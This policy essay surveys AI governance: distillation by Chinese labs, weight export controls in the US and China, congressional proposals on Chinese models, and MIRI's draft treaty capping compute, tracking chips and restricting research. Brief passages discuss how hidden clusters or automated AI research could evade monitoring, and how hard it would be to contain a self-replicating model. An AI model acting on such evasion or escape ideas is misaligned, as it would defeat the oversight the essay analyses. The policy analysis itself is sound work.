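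In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about one five-hundredth of the text that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. That is too little to replace the first stage of training, but it could be valuable in the later stages, where a few good examples of reasoning or programming can teach a model a skill that was expensive for the original developer to produce.

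In September, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies also warned of large-scale extraction by Chinese companies, Yeni Şafak reports. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot tell how much, if at all, distillation contributed to K3's abilities. A provider can look for suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer may ask and hide the model's reasoning. These measures do not stop distillation completely, because a copier can train on the same answers that the provider sells to honest customers.

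The Commerce Department could defend its June order by arguing that access to a model eventually gives away the technology behind it, through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay identifies an awkward precedent for this argument: object code is exempt, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code. The argument for treating a model's answers as an export seems even weaker, since a student model imitates the teacher's behaviour and may have quite different weights.

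### Controls on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to put export controls on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open-weight release would have freed some closed models from control. Exempting those weaker closed models was sensible, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

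China may become the first country to license exports of weights in practice, since the Trump administration dropped the American rule without enforcing it. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Their draft covers a large model's weights, and also its source code, its design and the saved copies from training. According to ChinaTalk, a model falls under the draft if it meets any one of three tests:

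- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in recognised evaluations, on measures such as overall performance, number of uses or safety.

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, lists different conditions. It includes a further requirement that the model was trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety, and does not mention the training-compute test. ChinaTalk quotes the Chinese text on the thresholds, so its list is probably more complete, but the data condition could make the rule considerably narrower.

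No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations by October, but four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test covers models that the compute test misses. Chinese developers are short of chips, and mixture-of-experts designs let them build very large models that use little computation per token. Developers can avoid the parameter test by keeping their models just under 2 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit just below the American limits.

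The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so K3 stays available. Exports involving open-source AI would qualify for simpler procedures such as automatic licences. It is less clear whether a company would need a licence to publish a new model above the thresholds. ChinaTalk notes that a registration form issued with the draft includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. It also notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

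The American letter of June restricted foreigners who used a model through a website and never received the weights. The Chinese ministry instead said that foreign customers could keep using restricted models through websites and apps, but that installing such a model on machines abroad would count as an export. The Chinese approach is easier to defend as a control on technology because it controls where the model's files go, but it does not stop a foreign user from asking a hosted model for help with an attack.

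The Chinese ministries allowed a month for comments, and the licence requirement takes effect only when they issue the revised catalogue. In the meantime, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including deals they had already begun.

### Hosts, employers and agencies

Feng's report describes how people in Silicon Valley began debating whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models when Moonshot published K3. A ban could require American websites to remove K3's weights, but Moonshot also distributes them through ModelScope, a Chinese site, and private copies would remain. Enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching people's drives. American officials faced much the same difficulty in the 1990s, after Pretty Good Privacy had spread abroad.

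A rule has more effect on organisations that use a model openly. A company that sells access to K3 needs many chips, customers and a bank account, and a court can order it to stop. A large employer can tell its staff which models they may use and check its own systems. An agency can write conditions into its contracts. Similarly, Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from large hosting companies, which Moonshot has some chance of identifying, but not from private users.

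In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published 12 recommendations on Chinese AI models. According to Yeni Şafak, the chairmen want to ban the models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal security grants from paying for them. A Department of Homeland Security order had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies. Congress had not enacted the new proposals when Yeni Şafak's report came out.

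The committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use these models. Airbnb had built Alibaba's models into its customer support, and the delivery company DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families. The committees did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data at any of the companies. They found that Chinese open-weight models were cheap and capable, and that no American open-weight model matched them on both price and performance. A ban would therefore raise costs for the companies it covered. The chairmen also called for a national effort to develop American open-weight models.

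Even a limited ban has to define which models count as Chinese. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, by further training a base model from Moonshot. An agency that bought Cursor would be using Chinese weights that an American company had altered. The committees proposed that each AI system come with a list of its components, including the model it was built on, so that buyers would know its origin. An inspector can sometimes recognise a base model by comparing weights, but a supplier that hosts its model doesn't share them, so its customers would have to trust the list.

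## A draft treaty on chips and AI research

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back, so some researchers want governments to stop anyone from training the most dangerous models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The fullest draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to frontier development. It has 15 articles, with a commentary on each.

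The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree and that many put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, but argue that even this would justify a halt, which could last decades. They accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

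An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Both countries have to take part because a pause by one would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years.

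### Caps on training

The draft sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use.

| Training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | The $998 model of 2026, at 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek's V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | |

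The prohibition starts at one hundredth of the 2023 American reporting threshold. For a run in the middle band, the developer must submit its code and give the technical body supervised access to its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve the run in writing. The code may use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could allow exceptions for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

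The separate limit on further training deals with existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they might be able to prevent anyone from improving them much.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting compute instead.

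### Sixteen chips

Enforcing a cap on training requires knowing who is training. The draft therefore allows chips outside monitored sites only in groups with no more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they share a building, have very fast links or work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit on computing power equals roughly 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, so it would affect some universities but hardly any households.

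The table shows why Scher and colleagues chose 16. It assumes the chips run at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column gives how long they expect governments to take to register all clusters of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
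| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A group with 16 H100s would have to run them continuously for two years to complete a training run of a prohibited size, which is possible but impractical. Ten such groups working together with no loss of efficiency would need about 73 days. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it if the groups worked together over ordinary internet links.

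### From finding chips to checking their work

A limit on unmonitored clusters works only if governments know where the chips are. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, list its chips by serial number where possible, and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of any of these clusters below 1,000 H100s would have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

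The 120-day deadline conflicts with Scher and colleagues' own timetable, in which the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips continues into the second year. Satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000 H100s, but 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, informants and sting operations to find groups that small. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is enough for more than 6,000 groups of 16.

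Any register would soon be out of date if new chips could bypass it, so the technical body would track AI chips from the factories that make the processors and memory to the data centre where they end up. A factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips are useful for a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country had left the agreement.

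The draft lets owners keep running existing models, so inspectors must find out what each chip is computing as well as where it is. A site with 10,000 H100s could pass the prohibited level of training in little more than a day, so occasional visits would come too late. The draft therefore requires continuous checks at declared sites, using inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. The technical body could also slow the links between chips, so that a data centre could still serve customers but could hardly train new models with the methods of 2025. If no method is good enough, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant monitoring features to take another two to five years to develop, and more time to reach the chips in use.

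Members could also request inspections of suspicious sites they had not been told about. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The two powers would probably rely more on their own intelligence services. The draft also requires the technical body to give both countries everything it learns.

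If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

### Why the draft restricts research

All these limits are amounts of computation, but better methods get more capability from the same amount. The standard estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in 4.2 years. Anyone could then train a model with that capability in a week on 16 H100s, without approval.

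Governments could shrink the permitted group of chips in response. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall, they would have to cut it from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

Progress can also come suddenly. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. An approach to AI that needed little computing power would be an even bigger problem for the agreement, because no limit on chips would affect that approach.

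The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across machines in different places, manufacturing AI chips, and designing faster or more efficient ones. Officials would class each restricted topic as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but members would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted. The restrictions on chip research could be broader than they seem, because the draft's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors.

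### How much compute new methods have needed

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap on compute might slow them even without a ban on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined this possibility. Peter Barnett, who wrote the draft agreement with three others, listed 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he estimated the total computation used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and, where he could, the speed of the hardware.

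Many important methods needed very little computation. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Nine of the 36 methods took negligible computation. Most of these nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model, although some of the checks needed hundreds of chips.

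Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically unless very tight. For the same reason, he doubts that American export controls slow the discovery of new methods in China.

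Applying the draft agreement's own limits to his data gives a similar result.

| Limit in the draft | Methods within the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, above which training is prohibited | 36 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP, up to which training needs no approval | 24 of 36 |
| 16 H100s outside monitored sites | 15 of the 23 with known hardware |

The FLOP figures are totals for all the experiments in a paper, but the draft's limits apply to single runs, so even fewer of these methods would have needed approval. Of the eight that needed more than 16 H100s, seven are ways of spreading training over many chips. Someone trying to train a capable model on a small, hidden cluster would have little use for most of them.

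The study's gaps may bias its results in different directions. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and companies' secret work. It also excludes post-training, the source of much recent progress. But scientists with plentiful chips have no reason to use them sparingly, and under a cap they might get the same results with less computing power.

AI research also needs more computation each year. Among methods that required a measurable amount, the computation used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued until 2028, the typical new method would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. The draft's limits would then hinder research much more than they would have in the past, though a trend based on 36 methods is weak evidence for a forecast.

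### Checking on researchers

If caps leave much of the research possible, governments have to restrict it directly and check that others do the same. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the research depends most on a small number of people. The published credits for six large models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3, add up to 2,708 names. Allowing for companies that don't publish credits, they estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. The head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model.

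American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. They would also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in some organisations. An unfamiliar method in the code for an approved training run would probably mean that somebody had been doing restricted research. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre did this for former Soviet weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills.

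The count of 5,000 covers only the people who build frontier models, and many more people could find a better method. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The 36 people who made one small GPT-2 training program 31 times faster were volunteers in an open contest, and interviews at large companies would have missed many of them. A ban would still have some effect, because most researchers want a legal job and methods spread slowly when nobody may publish them. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

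Automated research would weaken these checks further. An AI system that can invent and test training methods has no employer to report and nobody to interview, and its owner can run many copies. Scher and colleagues judged that the models existing in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence in this way. By March 2026, an AI agent had found the improvements behind the fastest GPT-2 training run on Karpathy's list. That was a small, well-defined task with a clear score, far from automating a frontier laboratory, but tests of that kind need so little computing power that they can be run outside any monitored site.

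The draft permits inference because it assumes existing models are safe to run. If a published model could do serious AI research, governments would have to control who runs it and for what purpose. That would be hard, since even Kimi K3, if compressed, would fit on a group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored.

### Losing the ability to stop

Barnett's *The Closing Window* considers a government that does not want to restrict AI now but may want to later. He identifies 15 developments that could remove this option and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

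| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training on scattered machines; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
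| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the developments in the top row are hard to reverse because they create a method or a model that people can copy. A government that has lost track of chips can at least search for them, and chips wear out.

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He would stop developers from training these models instead of trying to contain them afterwards, because containment would mean monitoring every small cluster that could run one. The developer would also be strongly tempted to use the model, especially if it was mainly good at AI research, which looks less alarming than designing weapons.

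A developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, so other governments would have to watch the developer indefinitely. For a model that could spread and maintain itself, Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme measures such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He doubts that even these would be sure to work.

Barnett admits that nobody can say in advance where the points of no return are, and he takes this as a reason to act early. But the same reasoning would have supported early action in any previous year, and a government cannot use it to tell whether it is already too late. The argument is more persuasive for less burdensome measures, which are mostly what Barnett recommends. He wants governments to track chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, keep chipmaking in few places,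 and require companies to report dangerous abilities.

MIRI's researchers have not always favoured this approach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises in a footnote against smaller steps that only keep a halt possible, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

### Central control or resilience

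In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise of such an agreement. They expect AI to remain a tool under human control and argue that, if so, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation. Defending against superintelligence concentrates power in a central authority, but they think protecting against misuse requires spreading it, which often means making capable AI more widely available.

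*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that trying to keep AI from spreading is infeasible and probably counterproductive, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay. The 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and favours resilience, which distributes defences across society. It adds that governments find it easier to justify acting against a few AI companies than to improve ordinary policymaking, and may end up with measures that are more onerous and less effective.

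Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are too cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against for resilience to be enough. Even where defences can eventually work, attackers may have capable models before hospitals and power companies repair their systems. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but it does not show that an agreement would work better. Many of the same defences would also be useful if the agreement failed.

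The treaty's drafters accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people could end up in charge of it. To limit abuse by governments, they propose narrow legal powers, control shared among several countries, and openness about how officials use those powers. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being achievable. If it is impossible or far off, the treaty would create a powerful authority to prevent something that was not about to happen.

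The two sides disagree less about enforcement. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Scher and colleagues believe that limits on chips alone would fail as methods improve, so their draft treaty also restricts research. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a chip limit is as brittle as they said if it works only alongside a ban on research.

### Privacy, science and secrets

The draft would leave most households unaffected but would burden researchers. Foreign officials could question them about their work, and their own government would track their careers. Inspectors would also see training data, which may include medical records and trade secrets. The draft would require the technical body to log this access and forbid inspectors from taking data off-site.

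Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they would avoid it if they could. They hope to confine the damage to AI, and they see the research limits partly as a way to avoid monitoring everyone's computer. The burden on science would still be large, because the draft restricts general methods that scientists in other fields also use and lets officials revise the restricted categories as the technology changes. In the United States, publishers could challenge such a rule as a prior restraint. Scher and colleagues cite the American secrecy law for nuclear weapon designs as a precedent but acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved.

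Governments have secrets to protect, and Barnett expects them to resist inspections of military data centres and classified research programmes. Even an honest government would have difficulty proving that it had no secret programme. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreigners. These lighter checks make the agreement easier to accept, but they also make those sites an obvious place to cheat.

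Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Satellite pictures, electricity supplies and sales records could also provide some information about a site that inspectors are not allowed to enter. The START precedent is encouraging for large data centres, which inspectors can count much as they counted missiles, but less useful for a research programme that might consist of a few people and some ordinary computers.

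Scher and colleagues do not expect the United States or China to accept all this at once, and they sketch a path in stages. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including the locations of their data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate caps, inspections and research limits only after that.
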